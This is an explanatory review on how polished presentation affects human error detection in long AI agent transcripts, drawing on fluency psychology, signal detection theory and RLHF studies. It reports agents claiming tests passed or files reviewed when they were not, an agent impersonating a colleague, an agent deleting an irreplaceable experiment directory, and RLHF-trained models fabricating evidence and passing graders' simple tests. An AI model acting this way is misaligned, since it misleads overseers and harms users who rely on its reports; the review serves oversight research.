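# How fluent presentation affects error detection in human review of long AI agent transcripts

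## What a reviewer of an agent transcript has to do

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, code editor or terminal. Each run leaves a transcript, or trace, containing the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, its tools' output, any interim summaries, and a final report to the person who set the task. A reviewer is a person who reads some or all of the transcript and decides whether the work is right.

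The agent writes much of the readable material in a transcript, and language models can produce clean grammar, tidy tables and an assured tone as easily for bad work as for good work. Researchers want to know whether this polish (surface quality that can change while the content stays the same) makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. Psychologists, automation researchers and software engineers have each studied parts of this question, but mostly with tasks far shorter than an agent's run, and their studies often changed several features at once.

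### One run, part by part

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total price of two-day museum passes for two adults and a nine-year-old. The museum's page lists an adult price but no child price, and the agent guesses the child price. (This example is invented, but experimenters have given reviewers a real museum-pass task.)

| Part of the transcript | Contents | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
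| Stated plan | Look up both prices, add them, report the total | None |
| Action and tool result | Price page: adult pass €42; child pass, "ask at the ticket desk" | The child price is missing |
| Reasoning | "Child passes are usually half price, so I'll use €21." | The guess is in plain view |
| Action and tool result | Calculator: 2 × 42 + 21 = 105 | None |
| Interim summary | "Adult €42, child €21" | None |
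| Final report | A neat table, a total of €105, and the line "All prices from the museum's website" | None |

Suppose the child pass costs €30, so the family will pay €114. A reviewer who reads the reasoning can see that the agent guessed the €21 price. A reviewer who reads only the summary and the report can't, because the addition is correct and the €21 appears beside the €42 as though both came from the same page. Neither reviewer can learn the correct price from the transcript, so somebody has to ask the museum.

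Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A reviewer also has to consider who wrote each part of the transcript. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent writes its plan and its report, while the surrounding software records the log of tool calls as they happen. They compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. Reports are supposed to be shorter than logs, so the worse cases were claims that no logged action supported.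 One agent reported that all tests passed when its log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files, not run any tests. A language model did part of the matching between claims and actions, and hand checks showed that it erred in the agents' favour, so the true coverage is probably lower.

The transcript often contains the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the transcript contained something that contradicted the error before the failure surfaced, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. The paper opens with a run from an earlier collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining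 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The 72% is a rough figure, since a language model annotated the runs and the study has no human agreement rates. The annotator also knew that every run had failed, which a reviewer would not know.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how such errors unfold, based on 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 took place in a computer terminal, 565 involved repairing software and 102 involved analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa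 of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it occurred. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree.

Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into 78 types in ten families. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45.1% of the mistakes, and planning faults made up 24.0%. But only 35% of the faulty actions were new errors, compared with 69% of the reasoning faults. The rest resulted from earlier errors. The family labels are more reliable than the type labels, because two models agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30).

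The steps after the first mistake matter more to a reviewer. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% they carried on with new actions or declared the task done. In the software runs, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. Yet in 84.1% of the failed terminal and software runs, the last step was correct on its own, so a reviewer who starts at the end of such a run will find no mistake there. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,794 hand-annotated coding runs, where failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

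A passing result doesn't guarantee that the agent acted safely, either. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then passed the final check. They audited all the runs, including those that passed, and found 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

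These findings are about agents. The study also trained a model to locate mistakes, but it did not test whether human reviewers were fooled, and it did not vary how polished the transcripts were. "Looks correct" means that annotators labelled the last step correct. Rahman and colleagues describe their figures on recovery and noticing as directional. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

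### Fluent, correct and faithful

People who call a report fluent may mean that it is easy to see, is easy to understand, or looks finished. Psychologists call the first perceptual fluency, which comes from physical features such as dark letters on a pale background, and the second conceptual fluency. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied these two separately. Repeating a statement's content had a larger effect on judgments of truth, and sharper visual contrast had a larger effect on judgments of beauty. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in a review of metacognitive experiences for *Consumer Psychology Review*, see less need for the distinction, arguing that different sources of ease produce similar feelings and qualitatively similar effects. If Vogel and colleagues are right, an easily understood explanation should do more than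 a crisp font to make a false total believable.

A report can look complete without being easy to read, since even a dense one can have an entry for every item the user requested. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then mechanically checked the tool calls to see which files the agents had read any part of. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap, according to a language model that judged the reports' wording. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file.

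Polish is weak evidence of correctness, because content can degrade while the writing stays fluent. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a stress test in which models edited documents over 20 rounds with little human checking. The researchers compared meaning, ignoring formatting and style. Strong models lost roughly 19–34% of the content's fidelity, but less than 1% on average in Python code.

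Faithfulness is the match between what an agent reports and what it did, and it differs from correctness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. These claims often appeared alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to the wrong repository and reported "Done."

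In the museum run, if the child pass happened to cost €21, the total would be correct but the line about the website would still be false. If the agent had written "I assumed half price for the child", the report would be faithful even though the total was wrong. A reviewer can check both without judging the agent's motives. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on false reports of completion, defines them as a mismatch between the report and the recorded run, and does not treat the mismatch as evidence of intentional deception.

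### Telling a poor eye from a lenient one

Suppose researchers test how well people review by showing them 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones. Marking a wrong output as wrong is a hit, and the share of wrong outputs that reviewers mark is the hit rate or detection rate. Accepting a wrong output is a miss. Marking a correct output as wrong is a false alarm.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, turns these rates into two separate quantities. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas:

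d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before objecting, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs. The formulas assume that the evidence of error follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

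Now let the researchers polish the reports, and let the detection rate fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Two quite different things could have happened.

| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reports | 0.60 | 0.20 | about 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Polished reports, more lenient reviewers | 0.45 | 0.11 | about 1.1 | 0.68 |
| Polished reports, less discerning reviewers | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

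If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.11, reviewers can still tell good work from bad as well as before, but they object less often to both. They have lost some of that ability if the rate stays at 0.20. Urging lenient reviewers to be more suspicious can restore the lost hits and return false alarms to their earlier rate. For reviewers whose ability to tell the difference has declined, the same advice produces more false alarms per extra hit than before, so they need better evidence or better tools instead.

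Leniency can also be reasonable. If only 5 transcripts in 100 are wrong, the reviewer in the top row makes 3 correct objections and 19 needless ones. The more lenient reviewer makes about 10 needless objections and misses less than one additional error. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed error is.

A study that shows people only wrong outputs cannot separate these cases because it has no false alarms to count. It can report only a fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Nartker and colleagues faced the same problem in research on people who fail to notice an unexpected object while busy with another task. Earlier experimenters had asked only participants who were shown an object whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker and colleagues also asked participants who were shown none. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an object said yes, as did 7.2% of those shown none. This gives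 a c of 0.45, which means that part of the apparent failure to notice was reluctance to say yes.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, makes the same comparison with seeded errors, which are mistakes that experimenters plant so that they know what reviewers should find. Experts revised their ratings in 21% of the 312 cases where the AI's rating was wrong and in 17% of the 960 cases where it was right, so a revision gave almost no information about whether the AI had erred. Yet the experts could often tell wrong ratings from correct ones, even though they mostly left their own unchanged. When they scored how far they agreed with the AI, they gave a planted error a lower score than a correct rating 77% of the time.

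Calibration is how closely reviewers' confidence matches how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration needs its own measure because two reviewers can give identical verdicts, and so have the same d′ and c, with very different confidence. The less confident one may recheck the museum's price page before approving the €105.

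## How ease of reading changes judgments of truth

A neat table takes less effort to read than raw tool output. Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or understanding something processing fluency. Schwarz (2023) argues that this feeling influences judgments of both truth and beauty, even when the ease has an incidental cause.

### From ease to belief

Song and Schwarz (2008) explain in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* why a claim that is easy to read seems more likely to be true. Text can be easy to process because its content is familiar or because its print is clear, and readers feel the ease without knowing which caused it. They have learned, correctly, that familiar material is easier to process than new material, so they take the ease as a sign that they have met the claim before. They then infer that other people probably believe it too, which gives it a fair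 chance of being true. As a result, they see little reason to look for faults and go with the first answer that comes to mind.

Someone reading the museum report in this way would feel that €42 and €21 were about right and move on to the total. The feeling stops affecting the reader's judgment if they work out where it came from. Song and Schwarz expect, for instance, that a hard-to-read font will lose its influence once people notice it and blame it for the difficulty.

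Other psychologists focus on how difficulty affects thinking. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* describes one version of this account, in which hard-to-read text makes a task seem difficult, so readers suspect that their intuitive answer may be wrong and think more slowly and deliberately.

Song and Schwarz draw on two ideas that predict different effects on a reviewer. If readers treat ease as evidence of truth, an easy format should make them accept more statements, both true and false, which raises the criterion, c, without changing sensitivity, d′. If difficulty makes readers think better, a hard format should raise d′.

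### Colour and repetition

The classic test of the first idea is Reber and Schwarz (1999), *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in easily visible colours (blue or red), and others were in fainter ones (green, yellow or light blue). Students judged the fainter statements true at about chance level, and the clearer ones true more often than that. According to Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, this held whether or not the statement was true, so the colours changed response bias (c). However, half of the statements concerned obscure cities, for which most students could barely tell true statements from false ones in any colour, so those statements could not have shown much loss of sensitivity.

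The effect was also small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.) The true effect may be even smaller. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

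Repetition has a larger effect. People are more likely to believe a statement they have read before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to read the second time. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then judge the truth of a mixture of those and new ones. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies published up to 2006 and found that participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d about 0.5).

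Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) give a newer, lower estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with null results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this gave an effect of 0.37, on a scale almost identical to d. Repetition raised belief in true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33) by amounts that did not differ reliably, so repetition again mainly changes c.

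*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* fits a diffusion model to response times. The model treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds, here "true" or "false". Repetition biased people towards "true" and made them read faster. When the model included reading time as well as answering time, repetition also made evidence for "true" build up faster.

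The effect depends heavily on what people do on the first reading. In Ye and colleagues' data, it was 0.47 when participants only read the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When they judged truth from the start, it fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Earlier experiments suggest that the protection from judging truth first fades after about two days.

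The evidence on warnings is less consistent. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without a warning about false statements. But Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude from their own experiments that a warning makes people more sceptical at first reading and so reduces the later effect of repetition.

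Ease may not be the whole explanation for the repetition effect. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, tested whether reading one statement changes belief in another that it implies or rules out. One pair began with the false claim that no US astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, followed by the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Across three experiments with 1,020 participants, reading the first statement of a pair shifted ratings of the second. Ease can't readily explain why people would come to doubt a statement they had never seen, so they think mere exposure can change what people believe. An agent's early guess might then affect a reviewer's judgments of later steps, even if the agent never repeats it.

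### The Moses question

The Moses question tests people who know the answer, unlike the experiments on colour and repetition, where participants mostly didn't. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Erickson and Mattson introduced the question in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* gives their figures. Participants fell for such questions 52.3% of the time, even with a warning that some questions might be unanswerable. When the experimenters moved the wrong name to the front of a true-or-false statement, the figure was 26.5%.

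People miss the wrong name only if it fits the story, and they notice when the question asks about Nixon instead of Moses. In the best-supported explanation, as Song and Schwarz describe it, readers first compare the wording roughly with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if something seems off. Moses passes the rough comparison because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God that involved water.

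Song and Schwarz reasoned that a hard-to-read font would make a question feel less familiar, so people would look at it more closely. They gave 32 undergraduates two questions in either black Arial or grey Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. One was the Moses question. The other, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. They told participants to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer.

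| Answer | Easy font (17 people) | Hard font (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question: "two" | 15 | 8 |
| Moses question: "can't say" | 1 | 6 |
| Moses question: "don't know" | 1 | 1 |
| Country question: "Switzerland" | 15 | 8 |
| Country question: another country | 1 | 4 |
| Country question: "don't know" | 1 | 3 |

In this experiment, a hard-to-read font reduced the share of people who gave the obvious answer from 88% to 53%, both on the question that contained an error and on the one that didn't. People often cite the result as evidence that hard-to-read text helps readers catch errors. It did help them catch the error, but it reduced correct answers to the error-free question by the same amount. If giving the obvious answer counts as accepting the question, the font changed response bias (c), and sensitivity (d′) was zero with either font.

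The font looks more helpful if only "can't say" answers are counted, because they rose from one to six on the Moses question and nobody gave that answer to the country question. Which count is closer to reviewing depends on the consequences of doubt. A reviewer who becomes unsure about a correct report will probably spend time checking it, and the first count takes that into account.

In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question that named Joshua instead of Jonah as the man swallowed by a whale. The pattern was similar but weaker. Wrong answers to that question fell from 47% to 23% in the hard font. Correct answers to the question about Switzerland fell from 63% to 50%, though that difference could easily be chance. The larger fall on the faulty question could reflect some gain in d′, but the groups were too small to tell.

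The font effect on the Moses question has held up in at least one direct replication. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the first experiment online as a class project. Of the 51 people they analysed, 92% answered "two" in the easy font and 69% in the hard font (p = 0.04), so most readers missed the wrong name even in the hard font. The result can't separate d′ from c because they compared the fonts only on the Moses question.

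### Hard-to-read fonts as a remedy

If difficulty did improve thinking, reviewers could review better by printing every report in a hard-to-read typeface. The idea became well known largely through an experiment by Alter and colleagues with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose appealing first answer is wrong. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but the ball costs five. Of the participants who took the test in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who took it in a barely legible font.

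That experiment had 40 participants. Researchers including Shane Frederick, who created the test, later assembled data from more than 7,000 (The Learning Scientists, *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving*, 2016). *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but did not change how many problems they solved. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people of different cognitive ability, in different formats or in different settings. Because every problem in the test has a tempting wrong answer, a higher solution rate could have reflected either better discrimination between right and wrong answers (d′) or a shift in response bias (c), but the rate did not rise.

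Later studies also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether such fonts had failed because some people lack the numeracy to benefit from extra thought. The fonts did not help people at any level of numeracy. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read so that people would remember more.

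In one experiment that directly measured sensitivity, the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, a hard-to-read font lowered it. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, note that Thompson and colleagues had struggled to reproduce Alter's result, and that both teams had counted only correct answers. So they gave 76 students 64 short logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked which conclusions followed. Half the students read a bold, black font and half read a small, pale grey script. Sensitivity was 0.92 in the easy font and 0.51 in the hard one, on a measure that works like d′ but lets the spread of evidence differ between valid and invalid arguments. The tendency to accept believable conclusions did not change reliably. The hard-font group may have spent some of the effort needed to follow the arguments on making out the letters.

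*A hard to read font reduces the causality bias* (Díaz-Lago and Matute, 2019) reports a positive result. In its task, people tend to see a cause where there is none, and a hard-to-read font weakened this illusion. But the task contained no real cause to detect, so people who had merely become more doubtful of everything would have produced the same result.

### When ease helps

Some researchers expect easy text to improve error detection because readers who understand it without strain have attention left to judge it. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, describe an earlier study of health news in which people saw an infographic, an ordinary news story or neither. Those who saw the infographic were better at identifying false health news and more confident in their judgments. But an infographic also selects and organises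 its content, so the benefit may not have come from ease alone.

In their own experiment, Fort and Shulman gave 1,019 participants an easy or a difficult task before they judged anything. Some read a simple or a wordy message about technology regulation, and others named either two or eight leaders of technology companies. The easier tasks felt easier, people who felt more ease were more confident that they could understand current events, and more confident people were better at telling true information from false, as measured by d′. But only the effect of the tasks on felt ease was tested by random assignment, so the other two links could arise because some people were already confident and well informed. The experiment also did not vary how easy the misinformation itself was to read, which is what polish would change.

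In *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022) suggest why experience with both easy and difficult material might help. They trained people on a repeating sequence of key presses, alternating blocks with a steady rhythm and blocks with an irregular one. In a later test, the 26 people they analysed were better at telling the trained sequence from new ones when the rhythm was steady, and they showed no bias towards calling sequences familiar. Esser and colleagues suggest that people who expect ease to vary stop treating it as a clue to familiarity, and that ease then helps them notice finer differences. The result shows that ease can raise sensitivity (d′), although recognising a sequence of key presses is very different from checking an argument.

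Expectation matters for truth judgments too. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews work on the idea that people respond to ease relative to some standard, more than to ease as such. In several of these studies, fluent statements seemed truer only when participants saw them alongside less fluent ones. The failed replication by Aktepe and Heck is a problem for both this account and the simpler one, because they also tested unexpected switches from low to high contrast and found that these made no difference either.

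People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy-to-process ones tended to be false. Afterwards, they judged fluent statements less true than disfluent ones. Participants trained with colour contrast also distrusted statements they had seen before. On this view, people treat ease as evidence of truth only because the two have gone together in most people's experience.

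### From trivia to transcripts

Antes and colleagues point out that most studies of visual ease used isolated statements or headlines, while real accounts of events mix true and false details in a connected story. None of these experiments used agent transcripts, so applying their results to transcripts takes some guesswork.

The invented reviewer from the previous section objects to 60% of wrong reports and 20% of correct ones. If each effect raised c by its full published size, the colour-contrast effect (0.13) would lower detection to 55% and false alarms to 17%, and the repetition effect (0.37) would lower them to 45% and 11%. If reviewers judged each claim as they first read it, the repetition effect would be 0.10, and detection would fall only to 56%. These estimates are rough because the published figures measure differences in truth judgments, not in a reviewer's evidence of error.

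The effects would carry over at anything like this size only if reviewers relied on the feeling of ease even when they had better evidence. Participants judging "Osorno is in Chile" had no other evidence. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compares a model in which people judge repeated statements by fluency first with one in which they use knowledge first, and its new experiments favour the knowledge-first model. A reviewer who understands the task and opens the log should therefore be less susceptible than one who reads only the final report or can't follow the log. However, the Moses question shows that people sometimes fail to use knowledge they have.

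For repetition to have a large effect, reviewers would also have to read for some time without judging. Their job is to decide whether the work is right, which resembles the condition in which repetition had almost no effect. But someone working through hundreds of steps may read mainly to follow what happened and judge the work only at the end, which is closer to the passive reading that produced the larger effects. Transcripts also contain a lot of repetition. In the museum run, the €21 figure appears in the reasoning, the interim summary and the final report. The wording changes each time, but Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrased repetition has a weaker effect than exact repetition.

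The effect of contrast is harder to predict. If every agent's report is tidy, reviewers will come to expect tidiness, and the work on relative fluency suggests that it should then have little influence on their judgments. Within a single transcript, though, a clean final report follows pages of dense tool output, and reviewers might be more likely to believe it because it is suddenly easier to read.

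Reviewers usually know that a language model wrote the report, but this may not stop ease of reading from affecting their judgment. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that people believed statements less when the source was less credible, but that repetition raised belief by about as much regardless of the source. In the same experiments, adding a related picture made no difference to belief.

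Some kinds of error are also easier to miss than others. An agent that priced a child's museum pass at €2,100 would be making a Nixon mistake, which few reviewers would miss in any format. The €21 price is a Moses mistake because it is plausible for a child's pass. The details around it are also correct. Navarrete and colleagues placed statements of unknown truth among others that were blatantly true or false, and people found the unknown statements more credible when the others were true, even on first reading. A reviewer who has just confirmed the adult price and the addition may likewise find the child's price more credible.

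## How training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing

Developers train many language models on people's judgments of their answers, which can shape the answers to win belief. The statements in the experiments on fonts and repetition were not shaped this way. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, people judge a model's answers, for instance by ranking several answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

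The same paper argues that RLHF makes models more persuasive. Some arithmetic shows how that could happen. If a model is right in a proportion p of its answers, and reviewers have a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, then

approval = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier sections accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the reviewer approves 60% of its answers. Raising the model's accuracy to 60% raises approval to 64%. If accuracy instead stays at 50% but the wrong answers become plausible enough that the reviewer accepts half of them, approval rises to 65%. A reward based only on approval doesn't measure which of these changes caused the increase.

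In this example, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by only 0.4 points, because reviewers approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The gap between those rates shrinks as reviewers get worse at telling right from wrong, and if they can't tell at all, greater accuracy doesn't raise approval.

### Testing models before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even when nobody intends it to. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive. Wen and colleagues expected ordinary training to mislead people too, because people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their judgments will learn the same weaknesses.

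Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The model was Llama-2-7B, a small model released in 2023. The researchers trained one version with a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

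In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they observed how people checked programs. Graders wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset for that problem. This reward was a fairly good stand-in for human approval. It correlated with graders' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one grader and another and 0.49 between graders' verdicts and true correctness.

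Graders then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped recruits who did badly in grader training, including some who agreed with everything the model argued, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

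| Task and reward | Misses before | Misses after | All grading errors before | All grading errors after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The paper's often-quoted increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in wrong answers judged correct are in percentage points. In relative terms, these misses rose by about 60% in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The model's accuracy barely changed.

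In all three cases, the other columns suggest that misses rose because graders became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (a loss of sensitivity, or d′), not simply because they became more lenient. In the programming task, approvals and grading errors each rose by about 14 per 100 outputs while accuracy stayed nearly flat, so graders must have made about 14 more misses per 100 outputs and about as many false alarms as before. More lenient graders would have made fewer false alarms. The same calculation for the reading task gives about 11 more misses and 5 more false alarms with the task-specific reward, and about 8 more misses and 1 fewer false alarm with the general one.

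The graders worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and on the trained model's programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programming graders and for more than 70% of the reading graders, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

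Graders were also confident in many of these mistakes. After RLHF, they more often marked wrong answers to reading questions as correct with 100% confidence, while for programs they usually chose 75%. These figures are weak evidence about calibration, because the payments for grading programs deliberately discouraged graders from choosing "unsure".

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and misses rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. In the reading task, misses rose less partly because these models had no incentive to explain themselves well. Their poor explanations left graders unsure, and the study counted "unsure" as a rejection.

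### What the trained answers did differently

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented before RLHF was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. On a question about open-access publishing, in which anyone can read research for free, the trained model defended the wrong answer with what looked like a quotation from the passage, full of figures about national economies. Wen and colleagues identify this evidence as fabricated, but a grader agreed with the model and cited the statistics.

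The trained model also stuck to one answer, whereas before RLHF it sometimes argued for one and ended up defending the other, which graders noticed. It quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a grader who checked the quotation would find it and might check no further. Its remaining reasoning errors, such as a subtly mistaken claim about cause, were harder to spot.

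These answers were more polished, but RLHF also changed their evidence and arguments, so we can't tell from the rise in missed errors how much polishing the same content would affect error detection.

Incorrect programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and the one written after passed 32.6%. Graders could follow the first program well enough to see that it failed to handle one condition. They couldn't follow the second, so they wrote three tests for it and accepted it when it passed them all. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that graders looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

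Here the code persuaded graders even though it was hard to read. Song and Schwarz's account of the Moses question suggests that difficult code should make graders look more closely, and these graders did work slightly harder. But they put the effort into simple tests, which RLHF had rewarded the model for passing. Extra care helps a reviewer only if it goes into a check that the model hasn't already been trained to pass.

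Wen and colleagues also tried to find the wrong outputs without human readers, using a detector that examines a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector Wen and colleagues used did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

### Was it ordinary training?

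Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the original paper's strongest claim, that misleading answers emerged from standard practice. They examined the code and concluded that the reading experiment was far from standard. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model, and it gave the reward model none of the passage. They used GPT-4o, a later model, to compare the cut passages with the originals, and it rated 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

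In the approval formula, accuracy added almost nothing to the reward because the reward model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained usually couldn't have worked out the right answer anyway, so its main way to gain reward was to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, which looks more like guessing than reading. They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

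When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or on the order of answer and reasoning, not just on the missing text.

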